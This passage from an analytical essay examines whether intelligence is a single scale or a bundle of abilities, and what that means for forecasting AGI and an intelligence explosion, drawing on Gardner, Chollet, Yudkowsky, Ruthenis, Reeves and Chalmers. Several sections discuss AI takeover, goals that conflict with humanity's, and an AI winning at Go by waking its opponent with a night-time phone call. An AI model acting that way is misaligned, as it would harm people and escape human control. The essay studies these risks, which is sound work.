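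Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a judgement of this kind themselves when they write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If plausible metrics can give the same result there, they can do so for other comparisons too. Without a unique weighting, there can be no complete ranking with exact scores, but many particular rankings still hold.

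Different weights give different dates for when an AI system overtakes a person, so a forecast gives a period rather than a single date. Suppose that the AI system's score for handling objects rises by 10 points a year and nothing else changes. With equal weights, it is already ahead of the person. With a weight of 0.7 on handling objects, it moves ahead after about 3.7 years, when that score passes 47. After five years the score reaches the person's 60, and from then on no weighting puts the person ahead. In this example, the arbitrary choice of weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe can move the date by up to five years. If the list included an ability in which the machine trailed the person and made no progress, the period of disagreement would never end.

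Kelly points out that, two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting. He offers this as a reason to doubt that any one AI will do everything better than people. But engines still transformed the economy, and a forecaster who waited for one machine to beat people at every task would have missed the industrial revolution. AI might likewise transform the economy even if no single system ever does everything better than people.

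### Separate intelligences and trade-offs

The best-known psychological version of the bundle view comes from Howard Gardner's book *Frames of Mind* (1983). Gardner proposed separate linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial and bodily intelligences, along with one for understanding other people and one for understanding oneself. He argued that people are naturally equipped for these particular kinds of mental work and have no all-purpose mechanism for processing information. His evidence included cases of brain damage that destroyed one ability and spared others, and people with one extraordinary talent and serious difficulties elsewhere.

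Psychologists who study test scores reply by pointing to the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively. If musical and linguistic intelligence were independent, the ability to tell notes apart should not have correlated with classics at 0.66 among Spearman's schoolchildren. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published in Notes from the Circus, the writer Mike Brock states the challenge that anyone who says intelligence can't be ranked has to explain why the rankings keep agreeing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, but that claim is wrong for the skills that IQ tests cover.

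The reply doesn't refute all of Gardner's theory. Physically separate abilities can still correlate, as the sampling and mutualism models show, so losing one of them to brain damage doesn't contradict the positive manifold. Standard tests also measure little of a person's ability to dance or comfort a friend, and those abilities may correlate only weakly with the rest. Gardner had good reason to claim that the mind has distinct parts, but not to suggest that strength in one part reveals little about strength in the others.

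Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a different claim, that some abilities compete with each other. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Her main example is the tension between exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. A diner who returns to a favourite restaurant gets a good meal but learns nothing, while one who tries a new place may eat badly or find something better. The same choice arises in a search for ideas. A narrow search makes small changes to the current best idea and quickly finds something good enough, but it can get stuck there and miss better ideas that are very different. A broad search can find those ideas, but it also wastes time on bad ones.

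Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that evolution handled the conflict between exploring and exploiting by giving the two strategies to different stages of life. Young children are noisy, impulsive and bad at planning, which suits broad search, while their parents keep them fed. Adults have the focus to act on what they learned as children. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, she described experiments in which children and adults had to solve a problem. Adults did better when the correct hypothesis was obvious, but four-year-olds did better than undergraduates when it was unlikely.

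This is good evidence against treating a child as an adult with less of every ability. But abilities can trade off within one mind and still correlate positively across minds. A household with a fixed income that spends more on rent has less left for food, yet rich households spend more than poor ones on both. Similarly, a brain with fixed resources may have to give up some planning ability to gain flexibility, while a brain with more resources has more of both.

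AI developers increase the resources available to their systems every year, so every ability can improve over time even if abilities trade off against each other at any given level of resources. Developers can also avoid this particular conflict by running several copies of a system at once, with some searching broadly while others refine the best ideas so far, much as Gopnik describes honeybees dividing the work between scouts and workers. Her argument still gives a reason to expect any single system with fixed resources to be better at some things than others.

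### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence is itself specialised, so matching it would not make a machine general. In their view, evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world, and people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, so on their account he is good only by the standards of a species that is bad at chess. Yann LeCun, a co-author and Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, attributes this weakness to memory, since people can't keep track of enough possible sequences of moves.

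They want researchers to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to perform best in each field, with one AI predicting how proteins fold and a different one folding laundry.

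Part of their case depends on the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise loosely as the principle that no single algorithm works best for every problem. The version that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 is more specific. Take a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A problem is a function f that assigns a score to each candidate, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. A search algorithm picks candidates one at a time, sees each score before it picks again, and never picks the same candidate twice. For any two such algorithms a and b, any number of picks m and any sequence of m scores s,

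Σ P(s | f, m, a) = Σ P(s | f, m, b), where both sums run over every possible problem f.

Here P(s | f, m, a) is the chance that algorithm a gets exactly the scores s in its first m picks on problem f. So all algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems, by any measure that depends only on the scores they get.

Suppose each of three boxes either contains a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. One player always opens the first box and then the second. Another opens the first box, then the second if the first had a coin and the third if it didn't. Each player finds two coins in two of the arrangements, one coin in four and none in two. Adapting to what was in the first box doesn't help the second player, because across all the arrangements the contents of one box carry no information about the others.

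The theorem depends on giving every possible problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems are pure noise. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 rules that give a yes or no answer to each of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits, but fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits. All but a tiny fraction of the rules therefore have so little pattern that no program could state them in much less space than a full list of the answers. The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of problems, but only if shuffling the candidates in any problem always gives another problem in the set. Real problems don't form such a set, because shuffling can turn a useful problem into one nobody needs to solve, such as recognising faces in photographs whose pixels have been scrambled into noise.

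The forum post *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* uses the theorem to argue that random search and its variants are the only generally intelligent algorithms. This is wrong even under the theorem's assumptions, where random search performs only as well as every other algorithm. On problems with structure, algorithms that exploit the structure easily outperform it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be decisive if every task had to be learned from scratch, but someone who learns to read can use the skill for law, cooking and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete. Work on proteins has so far favored specialist systems, although in a published conversation LeCun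 and Manyika (2026) mention the hope that more generic models will eventually make a wider set of scientific predictions.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun in December 2025, after LeCun dismissed general intelligence on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and so could in principle learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build 747s.

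Hassabis is right about the distinction. The no-free-lunch argument rests on the false premise that a mind must do well across all possible problems to count as general. Every mind must fail on nearly all of them, but a mind can still handle a vast range of the structured problems that come up in practice.

His appeal to Turing machines is much weaker. A home computer from the 1980s would also be universal if it had unlimited memory, so universality can't be what makes people more general than other systems. The appeal also ignores speed. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* notes that a person with pencil and paper could work through any AI program by hand, perhaps a quadrillion times more slowly. At that rate, one second of the computer's work would take the person about 32 million years. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly reply that people, with finite time, memory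 and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The chess and the 747s are better evidence for Hassabis. People, unlike other animals, solve many kinds of problems they didn't evolve to solve. This makes human generality a matter of degree, which is compatible with most of what Goldfeder and colleagues believe. A machine that could quickly learn to exceed people at any human task would meet their definition, and most forecasters would call it AGI. The forecast would change little if the machine were a collection of specialized programs, with another program that passed each task to the right one.

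### Abilities with and without ceilings

The bundle view is most useful for forecasting when its proponents drop the claim that minds can't be compared and focus on how each ability grows. Some abilities may stay near zero for years while others pass the best humans and keep improving. Noahpinion observes that AI reached mathematicians' work before truck drivers' work, and that employment in long-distance trucking is slightly higher than a decade ago. How closely AI abilities have risen together so far has to be measured, but they could still diverge later because they have different ceilings.

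| Ability | What limits it | Room above the best people |
|---|---|---|
| Playing checkers | Perfect play, which programs have already found | Very little |
| Recalling a fixed text | Complete accuracy | Large for long texts, but finite |
| Playing chess | Perfect play, which nobody has found | Large, and programs already occupy much of it |
| Forecasting chaotic systems far ahead | Growth of small measurement errors | Little beyond a certain horizon |
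| Forecasting elections | Chance and missing information | Disputed |
| Finding proofs | No known limit that matters | Very large |
| Designing useful things | Physical limits on each product, but not on the variety of products | Very large |
| Running parallel workers | Hardware, energy and the need to coordinate | Very large |

Computer scientists proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no intelligence will ever beat a perfect checkers program. Recall has a similar limit. A system that reproduces every word of a book correctly can't recall that book more accurately, although it can still learn more books.

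For a chaotic system such as the weather, the ceiling comes from physics. Small errors in measuring the present state grow roughly exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the error grows at rate λ, and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches Δ, then forecasts remain useful for a time

T = ln(Δ/ε) / λ.

Suppose forecast errors double every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise by about 40. Better reasoning can make full use of the measurements but can't make up for their limited precision.

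The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, extend this idea to human affairs. They think that many important tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They predict that AI won't be able to forecast geopolitical events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people. This prediction depends on their judgement of how much pollsters and analysts are missing, because nobody can derive the limit from an equation.

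Mathematics is very different, because there will always be harder theorems to prove, so a better mathematician never runs out of work. No program can compute, from the length of a statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement had a proof by checking every candidate up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this. According to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, three years after it had described its models as good at grade-school mathematics.

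An ability without a ceiling can still become harder to improve. The Korea Times cites the finding of the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. More workers also help less if some steps have to wait for others. If a share q of a job must happen in sequence and N workers divide the rest equally, the job goes faster by a factor of

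1 / (q + (1 − q)/N).

When a tenth of the work is sequential, ten workers finish about five times as fast as one, and a thousand finish just under ten times as fast. A company with enough hardware could run a billion copies of an AI system, but they would still finish this job less than ten times as fast as one copy, so nearly all of them would be useless.

The sequential part is often an experiment. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, and argues that nobody can cure ageing just by reading the literature and thinking about it. The Korea Times makes the same argument with the Manhattan Project. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 percent of the cost, while 80 percent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. These shares don't measure how much each part mattered, since the project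 needed both, but they illustrate how an ability with no ceiling of its own can depend on slow and expensive work elsewhere. Smarter researchers may need fewer experiments, which would reduce the delay without removing it.

### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that intelligence has a ceiling and that people are already fairly near it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, this is the difficulty of the new situations a system can handle, relative to its built-in knowledge and the experience it needed. By this definition, if two systems do equally well on a task, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent. In posts from March 2026, which Noahpinion reproduces, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound".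 He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less as the ball nears a perfect sphere. He grants that machines will have greater speed and memory, but says that people can mostly get these advantages from external tools.

This kind of efficiency plausibly has a maximum, since no learner can extract more information from data than the data contain. It is much less clear whether people are near it. Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that the best way to learn depends on the mix of problems, so a mind could be close to ideal for the problems humans faced as they evolved and far from ideal for others. He also denies that a notebook can make up for a small working memory, because a person can write down 500 variables but still consider only a few of them together. A protein's shape depends on how large numbers of its components interact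 at once, and biologists with notebooks and supercomputers struggled for decades to predict such shapes before the AI system AlphaFold succeeded.

Even if Chollet is right about efficiency, the bound does not limit speed, memory or the number of copies. If people extract 80 percent of the usable information from what they observe, a perfect learner could extract only a quarter more from the same observations. But a thousand copies of an AI, each working a hundred times as fast as a person, could get through 100,000 times as much experience in the same period, if that much experience were available and the copies could share what they learned.

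In mathematics, programming and games, a system can often generate its own problems and check its own answers. But a country holds an election only every few years, so a thousand copies of a system would all study the same few results. A forecaster who accepts both Chollet's bound and the bundle view should expect machines to far surpass people in the first three fields long before they gain much of a lead in predicting elections, if they ever do.

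## The case for many abilities and one decisive threshold

A forecaster can accept that intelligence consists of many abilities and still expect a single turning point. On the threshold view, one ability or combination of abilities lets a mind acquire most of the others. An AI system that crossed this threshold could change more in a short time than in all its previous years of improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches this view by comparing species. Bees build honeycombs and beavers build dams by instinct. People have neither instinct, but they can look at both structures and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people can learn a far greater variety of things. He infers that human brains have some features that chimpanzee brains lack and that let people learn skills evolution never gave them, a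 capacity he calls general intelligence.

Yudkowsky uses flight to explain how g differs from whatever humans have that chimpanzees lack. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay in the air at all. A "Fly-Q" that summarised why some pigeons are faster or more agile than others would be little help, because it would leave out what every pigeon can do. Likewise, g describes differences among people and leaves out the abilities they all share. Yudkowsky finds the comparison between species much more informative. Humans are the only species that has landed probes on Mars and the only one that has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and neither task resembles anything their ancestors did.

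Only one species has done either, so the comparison can't show whether people have one decisive ability or several that evolved together. It also can't separate the effects of better brains from those of the knowledge people pass on to each other. The evidence on humans and apes bears on the second question.

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are among the cleverest animals, yet lions and leopards still kill them. If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees should enjoy some of the safety that people do. The post's author, who admits to being no expert, knows of no general pattern in which cleverer animals control or wipe out less clever ones, and suggests that people differ from other animals in kind. The gap in power between people and chimpanzees fits a threshold better than a smooth scale, although weapons and cooperation could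 produce it without any jump in individual intelligence.

General intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense doesn't have to match a person's. Evolution also gave people special abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. An AI might have the general capacity without these abilities and be weaker than a person overall. It might also be more general than a person. People write programs using brain regions that evolved for seeing and hearing, whereas a machine that could rewrite its own code might build a part designed for programming. A test of whether AI has reached human level could therefore miss the threshold in either direction.

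### How far apart abilities are

For forecasting, much of the dispute is over how much more work it takes to get an AI system that can do one thing to do another. Yudkowsky gives two extreme cases. A system that can drive blue cars needs almost no more work to drive red ones, while a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is no closer to doing anything else. Most pairs of abilities fall between these extremes.

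Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 even though it was a narrow system that could plan only in terms of moves on the board. A general system with the goal of winning might also learn that its opponent was human, that people play worse when tired, and that a phone call at night would wake him.

Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate how much different tasks have in common. An ancient Greek would have thought steering a ship and forging a sword were unrelated. Someone who knows about the brain can see that both involve planning in nested steps and correcting movements while making them. Yudkowsky expects people to find more such similarities as they learn how the mind works, so he thinks they should already assume that tasks have more in common than they can see.

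The history of AI has often supported the opposite view. One reader commenting on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 forum post by the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis, argues that people once thought logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each required a core of general intelligence, and that engineers then managed each without one. Chess and Go are good examples. Language is a weaker one, because the models that learned to write text also learned to program and do mathematics, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would expect.

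A decisive threshold doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares say it isn't one in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they write that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. The two claims are compatible. People don't have a bat's sonar, for example, but they can still decide which caves to leave to bats.

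Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what put people over the threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they suggest communication, abstract thought, something nobody has considered, or a mixture in which every ingredient had to be good enough. AI may not follow the same path, because language models learn from human writing about science and industry from the start. Poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning could be holding AI back instead. They write that once developers fixed the last such weakness, the system might suddenly improve, much as a little more uranium can start a chain reaction.

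They also suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough, since human brains are about that much larger than chimpanzee brains. But they report that the GPT models grew from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an estimated 1.8 trillion in about four years. That is a factor of 1,200, equivalent to tripling or quadrupling in size five to six times. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares still guessed that the later GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child. If they were right, making a model three or four times larger isn't enough by itself. Their account gives forecasters a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't provide a date or a way to recognise the threshold in advance.

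### Generality as all or nothing

Ruthenis makes a stronger claim in his 2023 post, that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. In his view, a generally intelligent mind can build a model of anything that mathematics can describe, however unfamiliar, and immediately use the model to pursue a goal. For example, a person who had forgotten noughts and crosses and heard the rules again could work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a game. A mind without this capacity would have to discover the square's value by trial and error.

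His first analogy is Turing completeness. A system is Turing complete if it could run any computer program, given enough time and memory. This threshold can be sharp, as adding stacks to a simple machine shows. A stack is a memory in which the machine can reach only the top item, as in a pile of plates. With one stack, the machine can check whether the brackets in a text match, however deeply they nest, but not whether the text consists of the same passage written twice. With two stacks, it can compute anything that any computer can, and a third doesn't let it compute anything more.

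The second analogy is probability theory. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning lead to the standard rules of probability, and people who break those rules can end up accepting bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose someone gives both rain and no rain a probability of 60 percent. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20, collect a dollar and lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. Ruthenis thinks reality may allow only one way to be generally intelligent, just as it allows only one correct way to reason about uncertainty.

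This second analogy does not support the all-or-nothing claim. A person whose two probabilities are 60 and 41 percent also breaks the rules, but loses only one cent. A method can be uniquely correct while imperfect versions of it work almost as well.

Turing completeness has a sharp threshold, but a reader of the post points out that it is extremely low. Even Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours, is Turing complete. If thinking is similar, AI systems may have crossed the threshold decades ago, with no further jump to come. Ruthenis replies that general intelligence also requires a way to plan with whatever the system can model. He expects this to appear only after a system has built up a large stock of concepts and skills, because if a simpler method existed, programmers would have found it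 last century. But this reply weakens his analogy. The threshold for computers is sharp because the requirement is purely formal, whereas a stock of concepts and skills can grow gradually.

Turing completeness doesn't guarantee reliability any more than it guarantees speed. Two Turing-complete machines might carry out the same 1,000-step calculation, one making an error every 100 steps on average and the other every 10,000. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000, for the first machine and 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 percent, for the second. Only the second is useful for this job, although both are equally universal. Most of what people want from an AI system depends on differences of this kind.

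Even a real jump might not take AI past people. Another reader asked Ruthenis whether people have the general-intelligence property and, if so, why an AI that acquired it would be better than a person at taking over the world. Ruthenis answered that nearly everyone has it, but that people are limited by their brainpower and by how little control they have over their own instincts. He saw no reason for an AI to stall at the same level. But the reader was arguing that the jump could end there, even if progress then continued. Suppose a system jumps from 20 to 50 on a scale where people score 60, then gains five points a year. Researchers would have two years to study a general mind that was still weaker than their own.

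Ruthenis accepts that such a period is possible. The general part of a new system might have little computing power at first, and older habits might usually override it, so the system would reach its potential only gradually. He notes that people with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before building civilisations. But he doubts that researchers would notice a weak general mind, because from the outside it would look like a system with many learned tricks. He also thinks the period could be very short if generality first appeared in a model that was already huge.

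With these qualifications, the all-or-nothing claim is compatible with either a sudden leap or a smooth curve, but its prediction about science is firmer. Ruthenis argues that a system below the threshold can't contribute truly new results, even in mathematics, because inventing a new field takes the same machinery as every other kind of general thinking. He wrote in *A Bear Case* in March 2025 that language models contained no seed of generality and that he didn't expect longer chains of reasoning to solve mathematics. He added that if they did, the rest of his predictions might fail too.

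The evidence since then has gone against him. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians' shock at the power of AI had turned into something like wonder by the start of 2026, and a challenge that February gave AI models a week to solve ten research-level questions. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI proving dozens of theorems. By early March, its author thought their January forecast for software tasks was clearly too cautious.

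Language models may have crossed the threshold without the dramatic break that Ruthenis expected. Or they may still be below it, in which case a system doesn't need general intelligence to prove new theorems. Ruthenis anticipated the second possibility in the discussion of his 2023 post. A model that has read everything can combine two distant ideas even if no one person knows both, and he wouldn't count this as real novelty. But if combining known ideas is enough to prove dozens of new theorems, a forecaster can expect a good deal of progress, at least in mathematics, even if no system crosses the threshold.

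Ruthenis also argues that if intelligence were only a collection of special skills, people should sometimes see an octopus succeed by a plan they couldn't follow even in principle, and they never do. This is suggestive, but people found the behaviour of animals and the planets baffling for most of history. Their understanding improved gradually through centuries of shared observation and better instruments, long after they had modern brains.

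### Blatant weaknesses and supersized machines

Daniel Reeves proposes a much looser threshold in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a July 2025 essay in AGI Friday. He defines AGI as the point at which AI no longer has any blatant deficiency compared with people. At the time, AI was far better than people at chess and arithmetic but couldn't do the work of a remote employee. Reeves grants that nobody will be able to name the exact day when the last such weakness disappears, but a growing child also becomes smarter than a chimpanzee without anyone being able to name the day.

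This is close to requiring that AI dominate people, with small shortfalls allowed. Reeves then concedes that human adults aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, so he compares them by power instead. People can irrigate deserts, wipe out diseases and drive a car on the Moon, and chimpanzees survive because people let them. This gives him two thresholds, which could be years apart. An AI that could run companies and design new diseases but couldn't fold laundry would have reached the second but not the first. Anyone worried about what AI might do to the world should watch for the second.

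Reeves concludes that it mostly doesn't matter whether AI crosses the threshold suddenly, because if AI becomes more capable than humanity and has goals that conflict with ours, the danger is the same either way. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their conclusion doesn't depend on speed, but they think the possibility of a sudden crossing leaves less time to act. They compare waiting until AI beats everyone at everything to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon. Ruthenis thinks suddenness is most of the problem, because it would prevent developers from learning from mistakes on weaker systems.

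Reeves is right that a slow crossing can end as badly as a fast one, but it gives people more chances to find and correct bad goals, which can make a bad ending less likely. He partly concedes this when he says that a smoother path might offer more opportunities to shut the system down, though he also worries that people would get used to each small change.

Reeves answers those who say that intelligence has no single measure by borrowing from a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), which appeared on 1 April. The paper offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", so any future machine will be larger than people by some measures and smaller by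 others. Another is that people can already be any size they like, since they can stand on chairs or put on thick sweaters. A third is that a person and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone.

Each argument in the parody has a serious counterpart about intelligence, and the same reasoning would imply that no machine can be larger than a person. But a cargo ship is larger than a person, and nobody needs a formula for size to know it. The parody therefore refutes the claim that machines can't be more intelligent than people merely because intelligence has many dimensions. It also undermines the idea that people with good tools need not worry about being outclassed by machines.

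The parody doesn't show that AI will grow the way a ship does. Garfinkel and colleagues mention lamp posts in a footnote, as machines that exceed human size only "in narrow dimensions". Take a lamp post that is 8 metres tall and 15 centimetres wide, and a person who is 1.7 metres tall and 45 centimetres wide. Neither is larger in both dimensions. If the lamp post grew in proportion, it would match the person's width once it had tripled in size, and beyond that it would be larger in both dimensions. If it grew only in height, it would never be as wide as the person. Whether AI will overtake people on every ability likewise depends on whether its weakest abilities keep improving along with its strongest. The parody also doesn't show how soon machines might overtake people or whether it would happen suddenly.

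The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who argued with Reeves before the essay appeared, ended up agreeing with much of it. He still expects AI systems, however skilled, to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb to people and that harm the systems' own plans. He expects different systems to have different weaknesses and to learn to work around them, just as people turn on the light when they enter a dark room or avoid problems they are bad at. But he expects a system that attempts something big to run into tasks that it does very badly and can't avoid. Easwaran thinks AI could still threaten humanity's survival, but more strangely than in stories where the machine smoothly solves every problem.

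If Easwaran is right, AI may never reach the first of Reeves's thresholds, because some blatant weakness will always remain. It could still reach the second. How much a weakness matters depends on whether the system can choose its tasks. A program that trades shares can avoid markets it doesn't understand. One that tries to run a country has to deal with the people who live there, and if it misreads them badly, its plans will fail however good it is at mathematics. Easwaran's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt the most ambitious scenarios than to doubt that AI will transform particular fields.

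### An explosion without a single scale

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. A machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, which could do the same. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, intelligence can't explode without a scale on which to increase, but a single ability still could. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrites the argument so that it doesn't depend on any measure of intelligence.

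His version needs two abilities. Call them A, which might be skill at programming, and B, which might be some kind of scientific reasoning. Let A* be the highest level of A in any system that a given person or machine is able to create. The argument has three conditions:

- People can create a system with more A than they have themselves.
- Among people and the machines that descend from them, whenever one has more A than another, its A* is higher by at least the same ratio.
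- Any level of B, however high, comes with a high enough level of A.

Suppose the first machine has δ times as much A as its makers. By the second condition, its A* is at least δ times theirs, so it can create a machine with at least δ times as much A as it has itself. If each machine does so, then after n generations

A(n) ≥ δ^n × A(0),

where A(0) is the human level. If every generation gains 10 percent, A passes 100 times the human level in the 49th generation. If B needs a thousandfold rise in A before it increases a hundredfold, it gets there by the 73rd. Nothing in the calculation compares programming with handling objects or asks for a total score.

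Chalmers adds that the machines must actually use their abilities. A war or a decision to stop the research could prevent the explosion, and he considers such obstacles the most serious.

The second condition is also doubtful, because returns may diminish. If the first generation gains 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, A never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are less likely than steady or growing ones. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer.

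The condition also compares ratios, which brings back part of the problem with scales. Chalmers acknowledges that an explosion on one scale will almost certainly not be an explosion on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about large and small differences. Replacing intelligence with a list of abilities removes the need to weight them against each other, but the argument still needs a meaningful scale for at least one of them.

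In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends the idea of an intelligence explosion by comparing intelligence to strength. Nobody needs a theory of strength to know that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, even if it is unclear whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger. The word "strength" is useful because different feats of strength correlate. The grip strengths of people's two hands correlate at 0.76, and their scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72.

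Alexander then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become even stronger, which he calls a small "strength explosion". He gives real examples for intelligence, such as the invention of writing and the addition of iodine to people's diets, which prevented goitre and raised IQ scores by a few points. He says this shows only that an explosion is a coherent idea. The iodine example also shows how an explosion can stop, because a gain of a few IQ points doesn't always lead people to another discovery like iodine. A runaway explosion needs a long series of boxes, each containing what is needed to open the next.

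On the forum LessWrong, a critic of Alexander's essay used the example of a "football quotient". Among people, knowing the rules of football probably goes with playing it well. GPT-4 would do very well on a written test about football but couldn't play at all, while a trained monkey might play well but fail the test. People's abilities correlate partly because they have much the same kind of brain, whereas a language model and a self-driving car have very little in common. Another participant accepted that AI systems have no equivalent of g, apart from the raw amount of computation, but thought that treating intelligence as a bundle of abilities only slightly weakened the case for an intelligence explosion.

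How much weaker depends on which ability B is. If B is designing computer chips or writing software, it is so close to A that the third condition is easy to meet. If B is winning people's trust or repairing pipes, better programming may bring it much later or not at all. Chalmers relaxes the condition in two ways. It only has to hold for one type of system, and the machines don't need B themselves if they can build other machines that have it. An AI that never learns to repair pipes could design a robot that repairs them, although someone would have to manufacture and test the robot. The list version therefore predicts an uneven explosion, in which some abilities improve quickly and others improve slowly or not at all.

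It also moves the threshold. Chalmers notes that a system far below human level overall could start the process if it were able to improve on itself. In one scenario from the 2025 forum post *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, language models never become generally intelligent but still automate the research that improves them. The decisive ability would then be AI research, and forecasters could track progress towards it without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

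## Whether animal species differ along one scale

Yudkowsky's line runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to Einstein, so it assumes that animal species differ along one scale. Researchers have looked for a general factor in animal intelligence in two ways. Some give several tasks to many animals of one species and look for g, the general factor among individuals. Others compare the averages of different species and look for G, the general factor among species. Only G bears directly on Yudkowsky's line, because the line compares species.

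A general factor (g) among individuals of one species can exist without a general factor across species, and vice versa. Suppose memory and self-control are unrelated among individual chimpanzees and among individual lemurs, but the average chimpanzee beats the average lemur at both. Neither species would have a g, yet we could still rank their averages on one scale. Or mice might have a strong g because healthy mice do better than sick ones at everything, but we couldn't infer from this whether mice rank below crows.

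### Individuals within one species

The most consistent evidence for g in animals comes from mice. Louis Matzel and his colleagues have repeatedly given mice a set of five learning tasks. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that scores on all five correlated positively and that one factor explained 38 to 43 percent of the variance. Mice that scored well also tended to do well on tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, as is true of people. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) give a wider range of 23 to 44 percent for mouse studies in general in *A Modular Mind?*, but they object that the tasks are basically all spatial. If every task involves finding a way around, it isn't surprising that the same mice do well on all of them.

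James Herndon and colleagues found in 1997 that one factor explained 48 percent of the variance in rhesus macaques' performance on six tasks. They were studying mental decline in old monkeys, so part of this factor may be age, which can weaken many abilities at once.

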